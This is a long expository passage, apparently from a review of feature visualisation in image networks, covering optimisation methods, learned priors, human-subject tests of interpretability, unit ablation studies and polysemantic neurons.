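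Shifting, resizing or rotating the image at each step removes any detail that depends on exact position, size or angle. If a neuron detects lines at one precise angle, rotating the image by a few degrees at each step will make its picture less sharp.

Random transformations may also help the search reach a better peak. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. With weak regularisation, one learned feature gave a muddy, crowd-like texture. Stronger transformations gave a cable-like structure, which also appeared in the dataset examples. This match with real images makes the result more convincing than the picture alone would. Adding noise during the search improved some of the other pictures but spoiled others, so the researchers made it optional for each feature. Choosing this setting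 by eye would raise the same problem as the tuning in the early experiments.

### Learned image priors

Smoothness describes photographs only crudely, so a learned prior replaces it with a second network trained on real images. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). The search maximises the neuron's activation, a(G(z)), by changing z instead of changing the pixels directly, and the gradient passes back through both networks.

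Another version uses a model that estimates how probable an image is. For a class c, Bayes' rule gives

log p(x | c) = log p(x) + log p(c | x) − log p(c)

The first term on the right comes from the prior and the second from the network under study, while the last doesn't depend on the image. Maximising the sum favours images that look like photographs and that the network assigns to class c.

Learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. If a neuron responds only to beaks, a generator trained on photographs will still draw the whole bird, probably on a branch, because photographs rarely show a beak without a bird. A viewer then can't tell which parts the neuron responds to, which is also a problem with dataset examples.

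### Taking a different path up the same hill

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's main technical contribution was to search by adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up the image, rather than its pixels. They first rescaled the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. This is a form of preconditioning, which means changing coordinates to make an optimisation problem easier.

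If z lists the new coordinates and x = Sz is the image, then the gradient with respect to z is Sᵀ∂a/∂x. A step of size η in z therefore changes the image by

Δx = η SSᵀ ∂a/∂x

In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to one over its frequency, so S shrinks fine waves by that factor. Because S appears twice, a wave with ten times the frequency changes a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient.

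None of this changes the objective. As long as S is invertible, every image still has its own z and activates the neuron exactly as much as before, so the peaks stay at the same images. A penalty, by contrast, lowers the objective for some images and so moves the peaks.

The ring shows the difference. We use the objective without the neighbour penalty, start from a blank image, and set the step size to 0.1 for the constant part but 0.02 for the alternating part. After 10 steps the image is about (1.49, 1.12, 1.49, 1.12), which is fairly smooth. After 200 steps the alternating part has almost reached its full size, and the image is about (2.98, 1.02, 2.98, 1.02), close to the (3, 1, 3, 1) that the ordinary search finds.

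A real neuron has many peaks, so the path the search takes can determine which one it climbs. If coarse shapes develop first, the fine detail has to fit around them. The stopping point also matters, because a search that ends early never reaches the slow waves. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Its images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was still far from a peak. With all other regularisers switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, so in practice it seems to have some of the effect of a penalty, even though the objective doesn't include one.

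Colours need the same treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training set and chose three colour coordinates that vary independently.

### The 2017 recipe

The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* combines the new coordinates with random transformations and has no explicit smoothness penalty. It runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, the image goes through these transformations in order:

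1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 1, 0.975, 1.025, 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees drawn at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The network receives the transformed image, and the gradient passes back through the transformations to the wave coordinates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the pictures looked much better and developed faster with preconditioning than without it. They add that a fair comparison is difficult because each method has its own settings to tune.

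Researchers still use methods of this kind. *Probing the Probes* (2025) noted that plain optimisation often produces high-frequency artefacts, and applied the 2017 method to directions in activation space. *SALVE* (2025) combined random transformations with a total-variation penalty and a penalty on large pixel values.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

The method works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied the 2017 coordinates to a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, which Fel and colleagues did not see with older networks such as VGG.

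MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). It fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so optimising phases alone can still produce recognisable shapes. The only random transformations MACO needs are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

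On the ring, the constant and alternating parts can change phase only by switching sign. If their natural magnitudes were 2 and 0.2, MACO could choose between images such as (2.2, 1.8, 2.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.2, 1.8, 2.2), and it would correctly pick the first. But the 0.2 would come from the photographs, so the image couldn't show that the neuron's weights imply a magnitude of 1.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 approach on 500 ImageNet classes and three networks. (Their version of the older approach used ten transformations from the Lucid library, so it wasn't exactly the recipe above.) They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones. MACO's scores were only 2% to 8% lower. The difference was much larger when they showed the images to six other networks. For images made from ResNetV2,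 a deep convolutional network, the other networks gave the intended label 82% to 97% of the time with MACO, against 20% to 64% with the older method. This is a sensible test because an image that works only on the network that produced it probably relies on that network's quirks. However, it covered only output classes, not neurons inside the network.

MACO makes images more realistic but reduces activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise for one network, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less realistic. They acknowledge that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image unlike any natural one.

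In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) leave the magnitudes free and change the coordinates instead, which is in effect another preconditioner. They build an image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, and optimise all of them together. On the ring, this would mean adding one number to all four pixels as well as adjusting each pixel separately. The shared number's gradient is the sum of the four pixels' gradients, so the constant part would move five times as fast as in an ordinary search.

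They optimised images for the output of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, rather than for a single neuron. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise, adding random shifts and noise and using several CLIP models gave some structure, and the full method gave a coherent picture. They judged this comparison by eye. They also added prompts about rendering quality to some targets, so the multi-resolution method may not be the only reason those images look polished. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopted the method because unconstrained images transfer poorly between models.

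### Imitating the activations of real images

For a neuron inside the network, the method in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) first finds 50 image patches that strongly activate the neuron, each from a different photograph. Instead of maximising the neuron's activation, it then optimises an image so that the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for those patches.

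VITAL compares two distributions by sorting their values and matching them in order. Suppose a channel has the activations (3, 1, 2, 4) at four positions of the generated image, and the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 on a real patch. The lowest generated activation gets the lowest real value as its target, the second lowest gets the second lowest, and so on, which gives the targets (1, 0, 0, 5). The mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, which gradient descent reduces by changing the image. Repeating the same motif everywhere produces too many high activations, so the method discourages repetition unless the real patches also have it.

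VITAL weights each activation in the earlier layers by its attribution score for the chosen neuron, because matching every activation would also copy the background. If grass often appears behind birds but contributes nothing to a beak neuron, the activations it produces should get weights close to zero.

Görgün and colleagues tested several methods on ResNet50. DeepInversion, which also uses feature statistics, works only for classes:

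| Method | Correct label from ResNet50 | Correct label from CLIP | FID | Inner neurons: score against real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 | 0.31 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 | 0.26 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 | n/a |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 | 0.56 |
| Real photographs | n/a | 69.1% | n/a | n/a |

The last column gives the probability, averaged over 90 neurons, that a generated image activates a neuron more strongly than one of the 50 real images that activate it most. A score of 0.5 would be a tie. The scores for the 2017 coordinates and MACO are surprising because their images were optimised to activate the neuron, yet usually activated it less than the top real images did. Regularisation may have removed much of the activation that optimisation would otherwise have produced.

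MACO's 29% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who reported that even other networks could recognise most of the images. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, and MACO seems sensitive to such choices. Its accuracy fell to 2.1% when Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels. Rankings of these methods may therefore depend a good deal on who chose the settings.

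VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise, but they depend on real images by design. If all 50 patches show a bird on a branch, only the attribution scores can keep the branch out of the picture, and attribution is an approximation. The method also loses some local detail. For example, it produced a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure. VITAL takes two to three minutes to make an image for an inner neuron, while MACO takes less than half a minute per image.

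### Steering modern image generators

Diffusion models are much better priors than the generators of 2016, and researchers have connected them to the target network in several ways. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt so that a frozen diffusion model produces images that activate the chosen neurons. This limits the method for neurons that respond to a texture with no name, because a prompt can express only what the diffusion model links to words.

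Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a small network to arrange CLIP's image descriptions by how strongly each image activates the target. They then move a description towards the high-activation end and have a diffusion model draw the result, which avoids running a new search for every image. Their main tests were on regions of the human visual cortex, using a model to predict brain activity. Their images raised predicted activity more than a rival method's in three of seven regions and less in another three, and lowered it more in all seven.

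In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to looking for a single best image at all. In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point can be very different from a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. The image with the highest possible activation may be just as unrepresentative, even if the search penalises unnatural images.

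They propose drawing samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image under a diffusion model, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much activation counts. Suppose 1% of images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0. With β = 1, the relative weight of the active images is 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48, against 0.99 for the others, so they make up 60% of the samples. With β = 2, they make up more than 99%. Their procedure, EnergyDPS, approximates such samples by starting from noise and letting the diffusion model remove it gradually. At each step it estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation on that estimate, and nudges the image accordingly.

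Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 learned features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. These features were directions in activation space rather than single neurons. At similar activations (16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO), EnergyDPS scored 0.58 against 0.42 on one automatic measure of image quality and 6.8 against 4.5 on another. Human raters also found its images clearer. But a clear image can still misrepresent the feature, and a diffusion model tends to produce clear images whatever the target. The similar activations are a better safeguard against this, since they show that the feature still responds to the more natural images. EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

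## What does a picture of a neuron prove?

Better priors make a neuron's picture easier to interpret, but they don't show whether the interpretation is right. Researchers have tested claims about what activates a unit, what it signals on photographs, and what later layers use it for. Optimised images do best on claims about what activates a unit.

### Causes and bystanders

Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show their faces too. The nine photographs that activate a channel most could therefore all show whole faces, even if the channel responds only to eyes. Activation maximisation starts from noise and should add a face around the eye only if the face also raises the activation. If it produces eyes alone, then eyes are enough to activate the channel. This is the main argument for using optimised images rather than dataset examples, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) present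 it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* before testing it.

The argument is sound as long as no learned prior adds the rest of the dog to the image. Some practical evidence also supports it. Flowers activated Yosinski's apparent dog-face channel too, and traces of them appeared in its optimised images but not in its top nine photographs.

A picture shows one way of activating a unit very strongly, and there may be others. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that a pattern that reaches 70% of the maximum activation may never appear in the picture. If photographs contain that weaker pattern far more often than the strongest one, it causes most of the unit's activation in practice.

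A neuron's response can also peak on an image unlike any photograph, for the same reason that the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses of a coin slightly biased towards heads is all heads, even though a typical sequence includes many tails. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random static, in which every pixel value varies independently around mid-grey. If the neuron's activation measures how probable an image is as static, the image with the highest activation is a plain grey square. A typical sample of static with 150,528 pixel values, each with a standard deviation of σ, lies about √150,528 × σ ≈ 388σ away from that square.

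It is less clear how far real visualisations stray from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, report that optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish photographs from images produced during optimisation. It was right 99.49% of the time, though the task was easy because the early images are close to noise. By contrast, Görgün and colleagues found that images made with the 2017 coordinates usually activated ResNet50's inner neurons less than the top photographs did. The two groups probably regularised their images to different degrees. Anyone publishing a visualisation could, with little extra work, show how extreme it is by printing its activation beside the highest activation from any photograph.

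### Can people predict a channel's response?

If a picture reveals what a channel signals on real images, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict which photographs activate the channel. Borowski and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, activated it more. Some participants saw optimised reference images, made by the 2017 method, and others saw photographs.

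In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On correct trials, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often sure of their answer. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the optimised images.

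A second experiment, with 23 people, compared novices with participants who knew convolutional networks or feature visualisation. Expertise made no significant difference. Participants did worse when they saw fewer reference images, but in every arrangement they did better with photographs than with feature visualisations. The first experiment also compared randomly chosen channels with hand-picked ones, mostly from *Feature Visualization*. Participants scored slightly higher on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So cherry-picking does not seem to have made the published pictures much more informative, at least by this measure.

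One objection to the task is that the reference photographs come from the same extreme of the same collection as the correct answer, so someone who sees nine spaniels can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the channel responds to the ears, the fur or the lawn. Borowski and colleagues reply that people who want to explain a network mostly care about its behaviour on natural images. That reply is fair if the question is what the channel's activation indicates. But the task can't show whether optimised images are better at isolating what causes that activation, which was supposed to be their advantage.

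### Predicting the effect of covering something up

Comments from reviewers and audiences prompted the 2021 experiment, which directly tested people's understanding of what causes a channel to activate. It was based on the idea that someone with this understanding should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of the image disappears.

Zimmermann and colleagues made two copies of each photograph that strongly activated one of 18 GoogLeNet channels. They placed a plain square on one copy where it reduced the activation most, and on the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The analysis covered 50 online participants in each of five conditions, selected from 323 who took part, plus the two lead researchers as experts.

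| Task | Optimised images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the strongly activating photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same, second experiment, 23 people | 72% | 91% | n/a |
| The same, with one reference image instead of 18 | 64% | 73% | n/a |
| Choose the less damaging square, 50 people per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

(The abstracts give 65% and 68% for two of the optimised-image scores.)

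In the covering task, optimised images improved accuracy by about seven points compared with no reference images. Photographs did just as well, and so did a mixture of the two, which *Feature Visualization* had suggested might work better than either. Blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch gave no further advantage. Participants could have reached 63% accuracy without any reference images by choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object. The experts, who had designed the task and so understood it, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

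This result is disappointing for the causal argument, but the test was imprecise. Each square was 90 pixels wide on an image roughly 224 pixels wide, so it covered about a sixth of the picture. A square that size hides a dog's eye and much of its face together, while the strongest argument for optimised images is that they can show which of the two a channel responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed squares limit the test's precision. A fairer test would use smaller or shaped covers, or channels for which photographs are known to be ambiguous.

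### Newer networks and slightly harder questions

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, which researchers had chosen partly because its channels seemed easy to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the photograph-choosing task with nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included vision transformers and networks trained on 400 million captioned images. The team tested 767 units with more than 1,900 online participants and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

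None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every network. The researchers made no optimised images for the vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted method and they doubted a step in the one published method they considered. For the other networks, optimised images helped less than photographs, and tended to help even less for the more accurate networks. Optimised images were clearly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, though still far less useful than photographs. The improvement fits the idea that adversarial patterns are part of the problem.

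Some of GoogLeNet's good results may come from the visualisation method, which was tuned on that network. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the diversity of the images for each network they visualised, but they could not revisit every setting. All three human studies also used versions of the 2017 method. Newer methods such as VITAL and EnergyDPS produce much clearer images, and repeating the same tasks with them would be a better test than asking people which images look clearer.

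The most worrying result came when the researchers made a small change to the questions for two of the networks. The two photographs in each question had previously come from the extremes of a unit's range, but now they came from the 99th percentile, where one photograph in a hundred still activates the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to guessing when they were optimised images. The researchers checked whether the less extreme photographs might belong to a separate cluster of activations, which would have made the task unfair, but found a single smooth distribution. People who could recognise the photographs that activate a unit most strongly had evidently learned little about how it responds to the rest.

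### Different activity on the way up

Participants may struggle because an optimised crocodile and a photographed crocodile can both raise the network's "crocodile" score while activating different units in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an ordinary GoogLeNet by making visualisations for its output classes and comparing the activations in each earlier layer with those for photographs of the same class.

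They used rank correlation, which is 1 when a layer's units have the same order, from most to least active, for both images. They rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0. For example, if the raw correlations are 0.5 for two crocodiles, 0.3 for a crocodile and a pizza, and 0.32 for a photographed crocodile and its visualisation, the visualisation's rescaled score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

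The scores were around zero through the first two thirds of the network. In many of those layers, the activations for a crocodile visualisation were no more similar to those for a crocodile photograph than to those for flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes visualisations and photographs along largely different paths. I would read the result a little more cautiously. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, and two crocodile photographs share muddy water and daylight that a visualisation lacks. A pencil drawing of a crocodile might also score near zero in those layers but could still reveal something about the later ones. The study also compared only visualisations of output classes, so it doesn't show how well a visualisation of an early channel matches what that channel does on photographs. But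 it does undermine the use of a class visualisation as a guide to the intermediate steps by which the network recognises a photograph.

The same researchers show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its outputs for photographs barely change.

### How much the two extremes can determine

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a visualisation could guarantee even with a perfect search. They treat a unit as a function f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. The viewer sees the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activation values, and has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

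A neuron with just two pixels already causes trouble. Consider

f(p, q) = 0.9p + 0.1q and g(p, q) = 0.1p + 0.9q

Both f and g are highest at (1, 1), where they equal 1, and lowest at (0, 0), where they equal 0, so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1.

For more complicated functions, the viewer can do no better in the worst case than guess halfway between the two extremes. That guess is never wrong by more than

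(f_max − f_min)/2

According to the theorem, for any rule for interpreting visualisations and any function f, there is another function with exactly the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half of the range on at least one input. This holds even if the viewer knows that the function comes from a trained neural network, or that it never decreases when an input increases. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range, which is close to what Borowski's participants had to judge. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. The viewer can also answer the easier question about top or bottom if they know that the function changes slowly enough.

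The two-pixel example depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the search fixes the norm of the whole image instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image for a weighted sum is proportional to its weights, which distinguishes f from g. Fixing the norm doesn't solve the problem for a neuron deep in a network, because its response can rise and fall many times between its extremes.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but a method without one can still work most of the time, and 82% accuracy is well above chance. That success must depend on assumptions about trained networks, for instance that images resembling the visualisation also activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues looked for one such property. They started from a strongly activating photograph, optimised it further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction over the first two steps. Units with straighter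 paths were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score). When they included all 512 steps, the correlation weakened to −0.13 and was no longer significant. They call the evidence very preliminary.

### Pictures of channels that do nothing

None of these experiments shows what the rest of the network uses a unit for. A picture can't show that either, and the clearest demonstration comes from channels with no use at all. In ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels, or 0.69% of the total, that stay at zero for every photograph in the ImageNet training set. They generated visualisations of five of these silent channels and five active ones from the same layer. There was no obvious difference between them. A silent channel contributes nothing to the network's answer on any of those photographs, however interesting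 its picture looks. (GoogLeNet has no silent channels, and only 11 silent neurons.)

A unit's function also depends on its outgoing weights. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which Lehky and Sejnowski trained a small network to work out the shape of surfaces from their shading. Some units looked like edge detectors based on their incoming connections, but their outgoing connections showed that they distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones.

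### Removing units one at a time

To remove a unit, or ablate it, a researcher fixes its activation, usually at zero, and measures how the network's answers change.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that look most meaningful matter most. For each unit, they measured class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

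where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A channel that averages 3 on huskies and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A channel that fires only for huskies scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time from three networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was again no more damaging than removing the others. They warned that methods based on selective units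 or on finding a unit's optimal input, such as activation maximisation, might be misleading.

The warning is broader than the experiment supports. A detector for curves or fur may help identify dozens of classes, and would then have low class selectivity even if its picture is clear. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for such features. They also found that ablating units by fixing them at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, so a unit's estimated importance depends partly on the value chosen.

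Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to sort photographs of places into 365 classes. In its fifth convolutional layer, the photographs that most activated one channel showed beds. Removing this channel lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

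The two studies therefore agree on their measurements. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 23/365 ≈ 0.06 points, which is barely noticeable in overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less to overall accuracy, but they also found that the more selective a unit was, the more accuracy its worst-affected class lost. A selective unit is usually unimportant to the network as a whole, which was what Morcos had asked about, but it is often important to the few classes that depend on it.

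For over half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. That figure probably overstates the channels' importance a little, because it uses each channel's largest loss across 365 classes, with each loss measured on 200 photographs. But chance would not explain why the bed channel mattered to bedrooms. In another test, the researchers removed the five channels that mattered most to a class, and accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average. Removing channels at random made a negligible difference.

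In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) guarded against this kind of selection by choosing the important units on the training photographs and measuring the damage on other photographs. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on the same 365 classes of place. They labelled the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer by comparing activations with the regions that a second network marked as "snow", "tree" and so on.

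The four channels that mattered most to "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The researchers measured how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from other places, where guessing would give 50%:

| Channels removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | n/a |
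| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern for ski resorts also held on average across all the classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

These results strongly support studying individual channels, but they are weaker support for feature visualisation, because neither group used optimised images to decide what its channels detected. Zhou and colleagues looked at the top photographs, and Bau and colleagues relied on the labelled regions. Removing a channel also doesn't test whether its label is correct. If the "snow" channel responds to any large white area, removing it would hurt recognition of ski resorts just as much. A researcher could test for this by checking whether removing the channel also hurts recognition of white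 beaches.

A small effect from ablation is even harder to interpret. If a network has two bed channels and either is enough, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look useless. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation damages a network that has already adapted to having the unit, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. In other work, they tested this by training networks with a penalty on class selectivity. With much less selectivity, the networks performed about as well, and sometimes better. So a network may rely heavily on a bedroom detector even though training could have found an equally good solution without one.

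### From a picture to a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos see the trouble with single-unit pictures as part of a wider habit among interpretability researchers, who too often treat an appealing image as a finding. A striking picture makes people feel they understand the network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Researchers who already have a theory can read it into the picture, as in a Rorschach test. Leavitt and Morcos recommend that "one's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness".

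Their main evidence comes from attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to the network's answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that several attribution methods produced nearly the same maps as before. An ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps. People had found the maps convincing because they outlined objects. The early work on feature visualisation lacked an equivalent comparison with untrained networks, so it is open to the same doubt.

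Leavitt and Morcos ask for hypotheses that could turn out to be false, and show how to strengthen one in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some is weak evidence that they matter. A better version predicts that removing such neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons should hurt the recognition of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are for curves. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions made up of many neurons, and predicts that removing those directions would do more damage.

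Defenders of feature visualisation don't really dispute the logic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues present their work as a natural science, in which researchers study one network closely and make empirical claims that later evidence can overturn. On this view, a picture is only a reason to hypothesise that a channel detects floppy ears. Researchers then test the hypothesis with other evidence, as Olah's group did when they checked GoogLeNet's curve detectors using drawn curves and the weights between layers. Leavitt and Morcos explicitly allow an interpretability method to supply an intuition that other methods test.

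The disagreement is more about how often pictures are tested. Making a picture takes seconds of computing time, while properly testing one channel can take days of work, so most pictures in a catalogue of thousands will be untested proposals. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even their human task would cost about $25,000 for GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units. They released their data partly so that others could develop an automatic substitute.

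If pictures are for proposing hypotheses, the human experiments suggest starting with photographs sampled from the whole range of activations. An optimised image is most useful afterwards, when two candidate features always appear together in the photographs. For a supposed floppy-ear channel, the researcher could then predict that covering the ear will lower the activation more than covering the collar, that most moderately activating photographs will contain floppy ears, and that removing the channel will reduce accuracy more for spaniels than for huskies. The first prediction concerns what activates the channel, the second what its activation indicates, and the third what the network uses it for.

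*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also calls for stricter tests, though it does not directly re-test feature visualisation. It is named after a brain-scanning experiment that detected activity in a dead fish, using an analysis of thousands of locations that did not correct for the number tested. Choosing the most impressive channel from a layer of hundreds carries a similar risk. The paper recommends that interpretability adopt safeguards like those psychology introduced after its replication crisis, including registering predictions before an experiment and correcting for multiple comparisons.

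*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to Leavitt and Morcos and finds that methods that intervene on a network come closer to their standard, producing weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. But it argues that a properly testable claim needs clear criteria for success, predictable effects from the intervention, and "a stable causal unit" to intervene on. A single channel meets the last condition only if it does the same job across images.

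## Does one neuron respond to one thing?

Several quite different kinds of image can strongly activate the same channel in GoogLeNet, and a single optimised picture usually shows only one of them. *Feature Visualization* gives two examples. Unit 9 of layer mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, although they look quite different. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

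The ball channel has one meaning with several appearances, which researchers call facets. Unit 55 is a polysemantic neuron, a term for any single neuron or channel that responds to several unrelated things. A photograph that strongly activates the ball channel probably shows some kind of ball, but one that strongly activates unit 55 might show a cat or a car, and later layers need other channels to distinguish them.

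### Sorting the photographs first

Starting the search from several random images is an unreliable way to find facets, because the searches may all end on the same pattern, as most of Erhan's did. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) instead used photographs to guide the search. They studied AlexNet's output classes, such as "orange" and "pool table".

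For each class, they took the activations that its photographs produce in the last hidden layer, fc7, and grouped similar ones into clusters, or "styles". They then maximised the class score while allowing only the fc7 neurons that are active for one style to influence the image. (*Feature Visualization* describes this as optimising for the cluster centres, but Wei's method uses only the on/off pattern.)

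Suppose the score for "orange" is 3h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ responds to whole oranges and h₂ to sliced ones. An ordinary search follows both gradients and may produce a jumble of whole and sliced fruit. Switching h₂ off leaves only the first gradient, so the search produces whole oranges. Wei and colleagues got separate pictures for different sizes, angles and colours of the same object. When they restricted the search to part of the image, they got domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom for the "monastery" class.

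Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, left the network intact and changed only the starting image:

1. Collect images that activate the unit. For an output class, these are its roughly 1,300 training photographs. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000 validation images, that activate it most.
2. Record each image's activations in a high layer, which gives 4,096 numbers per image for fc7.
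3. Compress these to 50 numbers, and then to a position on a two-dimensional map where similar images lie close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average.

For "grocery store", the method produced images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop front seen from the car park. For "bow tie", it produced a tie on a white background, people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties. Hidden units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed more and more, first in angle and colour and later in the number and type of objects. The examples were hand-picked, though, so they don't show how common such differences are.

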